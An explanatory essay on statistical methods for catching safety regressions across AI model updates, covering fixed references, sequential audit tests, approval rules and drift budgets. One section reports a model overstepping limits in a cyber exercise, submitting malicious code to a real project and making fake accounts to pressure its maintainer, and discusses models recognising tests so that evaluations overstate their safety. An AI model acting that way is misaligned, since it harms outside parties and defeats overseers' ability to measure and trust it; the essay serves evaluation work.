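System cards give outsiders the clearest view of what developers compare a new model with. In 2026 developers usually chose one to three recent models. Anthropic, for instance, said Claude Mythos 5 was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in safety against attacks on AI agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

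| Developer | New model, 2026 | Main earlier models for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | Sonnet 4.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 (July) | Opus 4.8; Fable 5 for alignment risk |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Opus 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 |
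| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes GPT-5.5 |

The baseline changes quickly. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1's behaviour mainly against three models, all released after Mythos Preview, which came out five months before Mythos 5.1. These are new models rather than small updates, so the comparisons are looser than a strict incremental check. Using several baselines helps, since the verdict on Mythos 5.1 depended on which one a reader picked.

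Some comparisons in the Mythos 5.1 card go back further. Anthropic used the same judge to measure how often each model since Opus 4.6 misreported its own work during training. On the training tasks the models had in common, the rate fell from 0.59% for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Because the card shows the whole trend in one place, readers could also have seen a slow rise.

Comparisons with older models can also mislead. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, which attacking programs had created to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those earlier models were bound to do badly on them. To see whether Astra's higher scores would generalise, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Its benchmark of difficult conversations is similarly biased against older models, because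 OpenAI built it from cases that its existing models handled poorly. Anthropic dealt with the same problem in Gray Swan's benchmark by leaving out older models that recent attack competitions had targeted, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves a shorter record of past models.

OpenAI reports that Astra did as well as or better than Sol on all its safety evaluations. In one test with images, Astra scored lower on hateful content, but OpenAI notes that the drop was not statistically significant. Accepting a drop on that basis is lenient, because a real loss may not reach statistical significance in a small test.

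An outsider also can't work out the total change by reading successive system cards. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores in earlier cards directly with new ones. It has also retired tests that recent models pass almost perfectly. The scores it now gives for an older model may come from a later version than the one it originally released, even though the name is the same.

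## Checking each update against a fixed reference model

An evaluator can stop slow drift by comparing every update with the same frozen model, usually the certified one. If s₀ is the certified model's score, sₙ the score after n updates and ε the margin, each approved version must satisfy

sₙ ≥ s₀ − ε.

Apart from measurement error, the total loss can't exceed the margin, however many updates the developer has released. But the comparison gets harder to run fairly over time, because the models, the tests and the graders' standards all change.

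### Freezing the certified system

The evaluator stores the certified weights and settings, as in an incremental check, but has to keep them usable for much longer. One important setting is the limit on how much computation the model may use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising this limit changes the measured capability of AI agents, so an old score from a test with a low limit is a poor baseline for a new model tested with a high one.

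When Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing dangerous biology prompts far more often, SecureBio also looked at how the system refused. At first, every refusal was part of the model's own answer. Later, a filter outside the model blocked almost all of the refused requests. An evaluator who only counted refusals would have seen an improvement even if the model behind the filter had got worse, so it makes sense to test both versions of the model with and without the filter.

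The evaluator also freezes the prompts, the grading instructions and, if another AI model marks the answers, that model's exact version. For each update, the certified model and the new version answer the same prompts. The grader marks the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. The new version must pass a non-inferiority test against the certified one.

Outside auditors often can't check a commercial model against a fixed reference. None of the four models in Facchini's 2025 audit was still available to the auditor unchanged a year later. The providers' documentation promised between zero and six months' notice before a model was changed or retired, and in both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised. Facchini wants every response to include a record of the version that produced it. Auditors could then tell when the reference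 had changed, but they would still need the developer to keep the certified version running or give them a copy.

### Why the old model has to run again

Saving the certified model's scores and comparing each update with those would take less work than retesting the certified model each time. The comparison can be unreliable when people do the grading, because their standards change over time.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. All the votes were on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters can pick the better answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with many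 votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than people who joined in 2023. But voters' preferences between the two models held steady. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

An evaluator who compared 2024 verdicts with saved verdicts from 2023 would therefore have found that a frozen model seemed to have got almost eight points worse. Such a comparison could also hide real progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average model of August 2024 would score 78% against the average model of May 2023, but the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was about the same in both months.

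Running the old model again largely corrects for changes in graders' standards, because the graders are equally harsh on both models. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in standards from other frozen models and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### A sequential test for changed behaviour

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for an auditor who can send prompts to a certified model and its current version but can't see the weights of either. The auditor supplies a stream of prompts and a function that scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example on toxicity. The auditor also chooses a tolerance ε, the largest change to accept, and α, the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm, usually 5%.

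A small neural network, φ, learns to tell the two models' scores apart. It converts each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than ½. If b is the score of the certified model's answer and b′ the score of the current model's answer, the distance between the models is the largest average difference that any such network can produce:

D = max E[φ(b) − φ(b′)].

The test itself works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model has changed by more than ε. After each prompt, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

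S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Dividing by e^ε removes the winnings that a tolerated change would produce. If the true distance is at most ε, the average value of S is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. The chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The test therefore raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 for α = 5%. The network bets on each prompt using only what it learned from earlier ones. The auditor can check the result after every batch and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

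For example, suppose the score is 0 if the model refuses a harmful request and 1 if it complies, and the network has learned to map these to 0.2 and −0.2. Ignoring the small tolerance term, the wealth grows by 40% when the certified model refuses and the current one complies, shrinks by 40% in the opposite case, and stays the same when the two models agree.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on open models of about seven or eight billion weights. In the first experiment, they fine-tuned three models on unsafe answers to remove their safety training and saved ten damaged versions of each.

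| Comparison | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original against the damaged versions | 0 | Alarms in almost 80% of tests even for the versions closest to the original, with up to 2,000 prompts |
| Original against itself, with different random seeds | 0 | False alarms in under 5% of tests |
| Llama 3 against five versions fine-tuned on ordinary tasks | 0.0038 | Alarms in every test, with up to 4,000 prompts |
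| Llama 3 against Aya-23, a better translator | 0.0072 | Alarms in nearly every test after 100 prompts |

The tolerances come from measuring changes that an auditor might regard as harmless. The first, 0.0038, is the difference in toxicity from running Llama 3 with other length and randomness settings, and the second, 0.0072, is the difference in translation quality from adding worked examples to the prompt.

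In the third comparison, ordinary fine-tuning made the model's answers more toxic on average. One of the five versions, trained on tasks such as describing computer code and detecting stereotypes, was further from the original than a Llama 3 model deliberately trained to refuse less.

The main weakness of the test for approving updates is that it starts by assuming the model has not changed by more than the tolerance. If it raises no alarm, the auditor may simply have used too few prompts, as with the lenient rule described earlier. Richter and colleagues suggest using the test as a quick screen to decide where a fuller evaluation is needed, and they warn that it is not designed to find a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. The tolerance is also hard to interpret. Their estimates of the distance for some damaged models kept rising as they used more data, so the same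 tolerance may be lenient in a small test and strict in a large one.

### What a fixed reference catches

In the earlier example, twelve updates lowered a model's refusal rate from 98% to 93.2%, by 0.4 percentage points each. If the network's outputs lie between −0.2 and 0.2, each update moves the model by a distance of 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016. That is within a tolerance of 0.0038, so a test against the previous version has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm for a given update.

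After twelve updates, the model's distance from the original is 0.0192, five times the tolerance. Suppose the two models make their mistakes independently of each other. Once the network has learned the pattern, the test's wealth grows by about 0.9% per prompt, so a test against the original would raise an alarm after about 330 prompts. After six updates, the test would need about 3,200 prompts. The non-inferiority test in the earlier example would usually stop the model by the fifth update, because it requires the developer to show that the loss is small enough.

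### When a model loses an improvement

A fixed reference puts no limit on the loss from a single update if the model has improved in the meantime. The largest loss that one update can cause and still pass is

sₙ₋₁ − sₙ = (sₙ₋₁ − s₀) + ε,

which is the whole improvement so far plus the margin. If a certified model refuses 90% of harmful requests and later versions reach 99%, the next update can lower the rate to 88% and pass with a two-point margin. Users would experience an 11-point loss in one day.

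Tests that followed a recent incident show how large such an improvement can be. In July 2026, AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

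Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then built 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Another AI model simulated the internet, so no attack could reach a real person. The researchers measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined why models sometimes held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
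|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

If Mythos 5 were the fixed reference, a successor to Opus 5.5 could attack in 55% of runs and still count as an improvement. Comparing the successor with Opus 5.5 would reveal the regression.

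### Abilities the original lacked

A certified model can also look safe because it isn't capable enough to do harm. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the reasons it gave for stopping were mostly practical, such as obstacles it had met or expected. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this might partly explain why the rate rose to 7% and then 32% in OpenAI's more capable later models. The 0% score was accurate, but it was weak evidence of how a model that could overcome those obstacles would behave.

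Auditors are also unlikely to write a test for something that no current model can do. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote their scenarios after Mythos 5 had already attacked someone, and then ran older models on them. That is the right way to extend a comparison backwards, but if the certified model couldn't have carried out an attack, comparing the new model with it measures a mixture of willingness and ability. For dangerous abilities, an auditor needs to test the new model against an absolute standard.

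### Intended changes build up as well

Richter and colleagues' translation experiment shows that an alarm can be correct but unhelpful. The alarm was for a large improvement, with an average translation quality score of 0.297 for Aya-23 and 0.168 for Llama 3. The test doesn't distinguish gains from losses, because the network learns to bet on whatever difference it finds. After a year of deliberate improvements, a broad comparison with the original model would nearly always raise an alarm, and the evaluator would learn nothing from it.

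A one-sided test on a narrow property avoids most of this, but the property has to match what the developer still wants. SecureBio divides its biology prompts into three groups and thinks models should restrict the most dangerous topics, give verified researchers access to some risky ones, and discuss harmless or borderline ones with everyone. If a developer decides to answer questions in the middle group for verified researchers, a frozen test that counts every answer in that group as a failure would show a loss of safety, even though the model is following its new policy. If all three groups went into a single refusal score, the evaluator couldn't distinguish this change from a real loss of safety on the most dangerous topics.

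### How a frozen test wears out

A fixed test becomes less informative each time a developer uses its results to decide what to do next. Suppose a developer submits 100 sets of random guesses to a fixed test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and sees the score for each set. By luck, some sets score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The developer reverses all the answers in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across the 100 sets. These majority answers would get about 60% of the questions right, and with 1,000 submissions they would get about 79% right. On new questions, the same method would still score 50%.

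No serious developer would do this on purpose, but a developer who tries many training methods and keeps whichever scores best on the same test does something similar. If Cursor kept up its maximum pace of more than thirty releases a week for a year, a fixed test could influence over 1,500 decisions.

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial solution called a reusable holdout. A developer works freely with an open set of data while a program keeps a second set sealed. As long as a result is about the same on both sets, the program repeats the result from the open set. If the results differ by more than a threshold, it gives the result from the sealed set with a little random noise added. The developer therefore learns something new about the sealed data only after starting to overfit, meaning to learn the quirks of the open set.

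Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and see their scores on a public ranking. Under their method, a team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set amount; otherwise the ranking keeps the old score. This would defeat the guessing trick, since nearly all the random guesses would reveal nothing. Blum and Hardt proved that the ranking stays accurate even if teams choose each entry after seeing the previous result.

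This protection requires more test items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number needed grows with the inverse cube of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times as many in ordinary sampling. The number of items needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. An AI company whose teams each submit their own candidate models resembles a participant with many accounts.

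The Ladder was also designed to find the best entry, whereas a safety check has to report when a model gets worse. An evaluator can still use the main idea by telling the developer only whether an update passed, not its score or which prompts the model failed.

### When models recognise the test

A frozen test can also stop working if newer models realise that it's a test. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of Järviniemi and colleagues' runs. The newer Claude models, which attacked far less, mentioned this much more often and were better at identifying the purpose of the exercise when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*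 (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or test recognition explains the fall.

A new version can appear much safer only because it recognises tests more often. Suppose that two versions both attack in 60% of runs when they don't recognise the test and never attack when they do. If the old version recognises 2% of tests and the new one 60%, their measured attack rates would be 59% and 24%, an apparent improvement of 35 points, although they behave identically in real use. The new version would have to recognise 99.5% of tests for recognition alone to explain Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%. Some of the improvement therefore seems likely to be real, but models can recognise a test without writing that they have, so these experiments can't show how much.

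Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nobody real is involved may attack more readily than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence of a problem, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when it attacked real people.

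This kind of recognition can drift like any other property. cheema lists the share of Anthropic's audit transcripts in which internal evidence linked a model's choices to the belief that it was in a test:

| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

No step exceeds seven points, but together they add up to eleven. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this belief changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so readers can't correct for it. The trend isn't inevitable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention being tested, although both could tell tests from real use when asked.

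### Sealed prompts and new prompts

Evaluators can slow this wear by keeping some prompts secret and replacing others regularly. The certified model makes both methods more useful, because it shows whether a set of prompts is easy or hard. Suppose the refusal rates are as follows:

| Prompts | Certified model | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used at every release | 98% | 98.5% | +0.5 points |
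| Sealed | 97% | 94% | −3 points |

The certified model, which has not changed since its audit, scores one point lower on the sealed prompts than on the open ones. The new version scores 4.5 points lower, and the extra 3.5 points probably come from training or selection that favored the open prompts. The evaluator should rely on the sealed result and retire the open set.

With new prompts, the evaluator has to run the certified model again each time, which adds computation to every check. But each new set also gives an independent estimate of the certified model's performance, while a frozen set repeats the same error in every check. If the certified model happened to score half a point below its true rate on the original prompts, every later version tested on them would face a target half a point too low.

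New prompts that come from attacking an older model are biased against that model, as with OpenAI's set of jailbreaks. Prompts that people write without using either model avoid this bias. Realistic prompts based on actual use should also be harder for the models to recognise as a test, though evaluators can check this only by looking for signs of recognition in the models' reasoning and activations.

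### Retiring the reference

Eventually the certified model becomes too old to be useful. It may not work with current tools, or it may fail so many of the new tests that comparing newer versions with it is uninformative. The developer then needs to *re-anchor*, which means fully auditing a newer version and making it the fixed reference.

The developer shouldn't be free to choose when to switch to a new reference model. If the current version is close to failing against the original, switching would make the accumulated loss disappear from later comparisons. A rule written in advance could require a new reference when, for example, the old model can't attempt a fifth of the tests in the current audit, or when both models score so close to 100% that a test no longer separates them. Facchini argues that a change to the model, rather than a fixed date, should trigger a new audit. A trigger based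 on events would also cover a provider withdrawing the reference.

Before the switch, evaluators should run both references on the same prompts and record the difference, so that anyone can still work out the total change since the first audit. The new reference also has to meet a standard that doesn't depend on the old one, such as a fixed minimum score. Otherwise the losses can build up again, only more slowly. If the margin is two points and the developer replaces the reference every three months, checking each new one only against the last, the model can lose up to eight points a year instead of two.

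## Approval rules that use more than one baseline

Checking an update only against the previous version lets small losses add up, while checking it only against the certified model allows updates that undo every improvement made since certification. An approval rule can avoid both problems by comparing each update with several earlier versions. Feng and colleagues compared such rules with simpler ones in simulations of medical software.

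### The rules that Feng and colleagues tested

In the simulations, a developer regularly proposes a new version of a diagnostic model, which joins a pool of candidates. The approval system tests the candidates on newly collected patient data, and doctors use the most recently approved version. The system removes any candidate that hasn't passed within a set time.

Let mₖ be a model's score on measure k, here sensitivity or specificity. Replacing version f with version f′ is acceptable if

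mₖ(f′) ≥ mₖ(f) − ε for every k, and mₖ(f′) > mₖ(f) for at least one k.

The margin ε was 0.05, or five points. The rules differ in which earlier versions they use as f. *Reset* uses the last approved version and *Baseline* uses the first. Both test each candidate at the usual 5% error level. Feng and colleagues thought a manufacturer might defend Baseline by arguing that the law only requires a product to be better than no software.

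Two stricter rules compare each candidate with all previously approved versions. They count an approval as bad if the new version is not an acceptable replacement for any one of them. The *count rule* limits the expected number of bad approvals and works as follows:

1. When the developer proposes a version, the rule assigns it an error level αₜ, the largest chance of wrongly approving it.
2. The rule tests the candidate against the approved versions, oldest first. It then tests it against any newer ones that win approval while the candidate is waiting.
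3. Testing stops at the first comparison that the candidate fails. It can try again as more data arrive, until its waiting time runs out. The error level αₜ covers all these attempts together.
4. The rule approves the candidate only if it passes every comparison.

Because the tests run in a fixed order, each can use the full αₜ. A bad candidate can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, which has probability at most αₜ, however many comparisons follow.

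The error levels αₜ of all tests in a recent window of time may add up to at most α. Feng and colleagues set α to 0.2 and the window to 15 time steps. If this budget were divided evenly, each candidate would be tested at an error level of about 1.3%, compared with 5% under Reset and Baseline. When a test falls out of the window, its αₜ becomes available for new tests. With an unlimited window, no αₜ would become available again, and the error levels for later candidates would be so low that even good ones could hardly pass, a problem statisticians call "alpha-death".

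The *ratio rule* also lets the developer earn budget back by making real improvements. If an approved version proves better than the last *benchmark* on at least one measure and no worse on the others, it becomes the new benchmark. The rule then requires

sum of αₜ in the window ≤ α × (1 + number of new benchmarks in the window).

With α = 0.2, the developer's error budget starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.4 after one new benchmark and 0.6 after two. A separate budget limits false benchmarks. Feng and colleagues reward new benchmarks rather than approvals because a developer could collect approvals by alternating between two versions that are each within the margin of the other.

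### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. They also included a policy that approves every proposal (Blind) and one that never changes the first model (Fixed).

In one simulation, the proposals slowly got worse, each losing 2.5 points on one measure and gaining 1.25 on the other. In another, the proposals improved for 15 time steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

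| Rule | Slowly worsening: final sensitivity | Versions approved | Rising and falling: final sensitivity | Versions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.788 | 1.0 | 0.697 | 1.0 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 9.9 | 0.801 | 3.7 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 2.2 | 0.749 | 43.4 |
| Count rule | 0.778 | 2.0 | 0.799 | 2.9 |
| Ratio rule | 0.777 | 1.9 | 0.799 | 2.9 |
| Blind | not shown | not shown | 0.711 | 99.0 |

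The number of versions includes the first one. With worsening proposals, Reset approved about nine updates and lost more than seven points of sensitivity. Baseline and the two stricter rules each approved about one update and lost about one point.

When the performance of proposed updates rose and fell, Baseline did worst of the rules that test updates. Once the model had improved, a declining version was still better than the first one, so Baseline approved it. Reset did as well as the stricter rules, probably because sensitivity and specificity fell together. A declining version would then be no better than the last approved one on either measure, so it would fail the requirement to improve at least one.

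The requirement did not protect Reset when each loss came with a gain elsewhere. Language model updates are probably closer to this case, since an update may make a model better at coding but slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### What the stricter rules cost

The stricter rules approve good updates more slowly. Feng and colleagues tested this with one developer who retrained the same model on a growing set of patient data, and another whose proposals were each four points better than the last approved version. The table shows average sensitivity over the whole run, which reflects what patients received before good updates were approved.

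| Rule | Retraining on more data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Baseline | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Reset | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Ratio rule | 0.825 | 0.757 |
| Count rule | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Fixed | 0.574 | 0.682 |

The stricter rules had average sensitivity 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than Reset. By the end, all the rules except Fixed had reached nearly the same sensitivity. According to the paper's text, the final models under the ratio rule and Reset differed by 4% on average in the simulation with large improvements, but the paper's table gives 0.802 for both. The table supports only a difference in how quickly the rules reached that level.

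The stricter rules may also have been more cautious than necessary. They allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals per window, but the simulations never produced more than 0.04 when patients did not change over time. Rules of this type lose power partly because successive models are so alike. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), which studies developers who test many updates on the same data, points out that the standard correction for multiple tests has low power because it divides the permitted error among the tests without accounting for how strongly the models' results are correlated.

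### When the population changes

The guarantees assume that patients stay much the same. Feng and colleagues relaxed this assumption by making every model's accuracy rise and fall over time. They made each proposal worse on average than the version in use. The count rule still kept bad approvals rare when the accuracy of all the models rose and fell together, because their ranking did not change.

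The rule failed when the models peaked at different times, because a bad proposal could look better for a while. It approved about 0.8 updates per run, and final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the unchanged model. Average sensitivity over the whole run was closer, at 0.687 and 0.712, so part of the final gap depends on when the simulation stopped. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before using either of the stricter rules.

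The ranking of language models could change in a similar way. A version trained against this month's jailbreaks may look safer this month but weaker once attackers change their methods. An update can also cause such a change, since users ask different things of a model that behaves differently. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which covers AI agents that modify themselves, adds a correction for this effect to its approval test but does not prove that the corrected test is safe.

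Feng's 2020 follow-up handles changing populations by letting the software abstain, in which case a doctor might decide without it. Abstaining adds a fixed loss δ. The system runs several approval policies side by side, from one that always abstains to one that approves almost everything, and deploys a weighted mixture of their choices. After each batch of patients, it multiplies each policy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where λ sets the speed of learning, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With λ = 1.6, the average value in the simulations, if one policy's loss is 0.2 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other falls by about 27% in one round.

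If the population changes by no more than a set amount each period, the average loss stays below δ + ε. In the simulations, Feng set δ to the first model's loss and ε to 0.6δ, so the method guaranteed an average loss of at most 1.6 times that of the first model. This guarantee is loose, and because it covers only the average, the loss in individual periods may be higher. The method also needs the correct answer for every patient in its monitoring data, and AI developers rarely have correct answers for open-ended conversations.

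### Limiting mistakes and limiting drift

The count rule both limits mistaken approvals and compares each update with all earlier versions. Some newer methods only limit mistaken approvals. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test that compares each update with its predecessor and gives the k-th update an error allowance proportional to 1/k². The allowances have a finite sum, so a total error budget of 5% can cover an unlimited series of updates. The test also saves human effort, because two versions can differ in accuracy only on inputs where their answers differ. If they disagree on 0.5% of inputs, the new version can be at most 0.5 percentage points less accurate, and people don't have to check any answers to establish this.

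Balachandran writes that this schedule rules out bio-creep "in the family-wise sense", meaning that the test probably never approves an update that is worse than its predecessor by more than the tolerance. But drift can build up without such mistakes, because each update can lose almost the full tolerance.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, close this gap by setting the tolerance to zero. Each update must be strictly better than the current version on a stated score. If the k-th attempt gets an error allowance of δ/(k(k + 1)), then with probability at least 1 − δ the score never falls. For the simplest version of their test, they show that a real improvement of μ passes with probability at least 1 − β if the number of test items exceeds

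(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

With δ = 5%, a one-point improvement needs about 236,000 items to have a 90% chance of passing at the first attempt, and about 500,000 at the hundredth. Sharper tests would need fewer. The guarantee also covers only the chosen score, so if that score averages refusals with coding skill, refusals can fall at every update while the average rises.

### A drift budget

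A drift budget limits the total change since the last full audit. If dᵢ is the measured size of update i and B is the budget, the developer may release version n only if

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ B.

When the budget runs out, the model needs a new full audit. If the measurements are accurate, the total change is at most B, because the distance from start to finish can't exceed the sum of the steps.

For an ordinary test score, a budget adds little to a direct comparison with the certified model, because gains and losses added up with their signs give the direct difference. If evaluators ignore the signs, measurement noise uses up the budget. Suppose the model never changes, but each measured difference between versions has a standard error of 0.3 points. The average measured step, ignoring its sign, is then about 0.24 points, so fifty updates use up about 12 points.

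A budget is more useful for the share of decisions that change, since that share can be large even if the average score stays the same. *Where Did the Update Go?*, the paper on declaring an update's scope in advance, uses a budget of this type. For update t, let ℓₜ be the share of all inputs that lie outside the declared scope and get a different decision. Then

share of inputs outside every declared scope whose decision differs between the first and last versions ≤ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ.

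The researchers tested this on two open models. They trained each model on medicine, law, a rule for sorting news and a set of changed facts, one after the other. They did this with ordinary training and with a protected method that penalises the model for changing its decisions on everyday prompts. A decision was the model's choice of answer to a multiple-choice or classification question.

| Measure after four updates | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
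|---|---|---|
| Changed decisions, ordinary training | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Changed decisions, protected training | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Protected training: upper limit from one direct comparison with the original | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Protected training: sum of the limits for each update | 12.0% | 17.6% |

For the protected models, the sum of the limits was about three times the actual drift. A developer with a 10% budget would have needed a new audit, even though a direct comparison would have shown that both models were well within the budget. A budget is therefore mainly useful when the original is hard to run again, or as an early warning that it's time to rerun it.

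The sum also grows quickly. With a 5% limit per update, it reaches 100% after about 20 updates, and the guarantee becomes meaningless. Smaller limits are hard to achieve, because processing the same questions in different batches changed between 0.4% and 1.2% of a model's decisions. If each update uses at least 1%, a total limit of 20% allows at most 20 updates, or about four days at the fastest pace Cursor describes. The problem is worse in open-ended chat, where different batching changed the substance of 11% of Llama's answers and 21% of Qwen's, so a single update could use up the total limit even without any training.

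### Comparison with the best version so far

Another rule turns every improvement into a new minimum. Version n passes if

sₙ ≥ max(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁) − ε,

where the maximum covers all approved versions. Suppose a model's refusal rate on harmful requests rises from 90% to 95% and then falls by 1.5 points per update, and the margin is two points.

| Version | Refusal rate | Change from previous version | Change from certified model | Change from best version |
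|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 90% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 95% | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| 2 | 93.5% | −1.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 92% | −1.5 | +2 | −3 |
| 4 | 90.5% | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.5 |
| 5 | 89% | −1.5 | −1 | −6 |

Every version would pass against its predecessor and against the certified model. Only a comparison with the best version would stop the decline, at version 3. The count rule includes this check for each measure, because a version within the margin of every approved version must be within the margin of the best.

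Measurement error makes the highest-scoring version look better than it is. If 100 equally good versions are each scored with a standard error of 0.2 points, the highest score will on average be about 0.5 points too high. That uses up a quarter of a two-point margin, and the error grows with every release. Evaluators can avoid it by retesting that version on the same new prompts as the candidate.

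The rule can also compare a model with a combination of scores that no version achieved, because the best version on one property may not be the best on another. Suppose one version refuses 97% of harmful requests and answers 90% of legitimate biology questions, and the next refuses 96% and answers 94%. The third is then compared with 97% and 94%, so with a two-point margin it must refuse at least 95% and answer at least 92%. If the developer can improve the answers only by lowering the refusal rate, it can lower that rate by at most two points from its highest level, however many updates it makes. This limit prevents the slow decline in Feng and colleagues' simulation, but it also prevents a deliberate change of policy, such as allowing verified researchers to ask riskier questions.

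### Re-anchoring after each full audit

Developers can re-anchor by making a newly audited version the fixed reference. This lets them change policy, or keep their gains without comparing against every old version. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and that an automatic rule approve updates in between, because their stricter rules can't control errors indefinitely without rejecting or delaying many good updates.

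Re-anchoring resets the allowed loss, so the rule for choosing the new reference determines whether drift can continue. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires a *bridge test*, a non-inferiority test of the new reference against the old one. Suppose the developer has replaced the reference K times, each bridge test allowed a loss of ρ, and updates may lose ε against the current reference. Then

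total loss since the first audit ≤ ε + Kρ.

This limit has the same form as the one for an incremental baseline, but it depends on the number of audits rather than updates, so drift still accumulates under re-anchoring by comparison alone, only more slowly. The table shows the largest possible loss after three years of monthly updates, with a two-point margin and a new reference every three updates. It assumes exact measurements and a certified model that refuses 98% of harmful requests.

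| Rule | Largest loss after 36 updates |
|---|---|
| Compare with the previous version | 72 points |
| Re-anchor, bridge tests allow 2 points | 24 points |
| Re-anchor, bridge tests allow 0.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Re-anchor, every new reference must refuse at least 96% | 4 points |
| Compare with the certified model only | 2 points |

Re-anchoring may not slow drift. In the earlier example, each of twelve updates lowered a refusal rate by 0.4 points. If the developer re-anchored after every fourth update, each new reference would be 1.6 points below the last, which is within a two-point tolerance. All twelve updates would pass, and the model would end up at 93.2%, as it did with an incremental baseline. Re-anchoring stops a steady decline only if the losses between two audits add up to more than the tolerance.

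A tighter bridge test helps but requires more data. With a tolerance of 0.5 points and a standard error of 0.3 points, a new reference that is exactly as good as the old one would fail about half the time.

Lonkar notes that the bridge test also has to use the same measure and the same kind of inputs each time. Changing the tests therefore breaks this chain, as it does for incremental checks.

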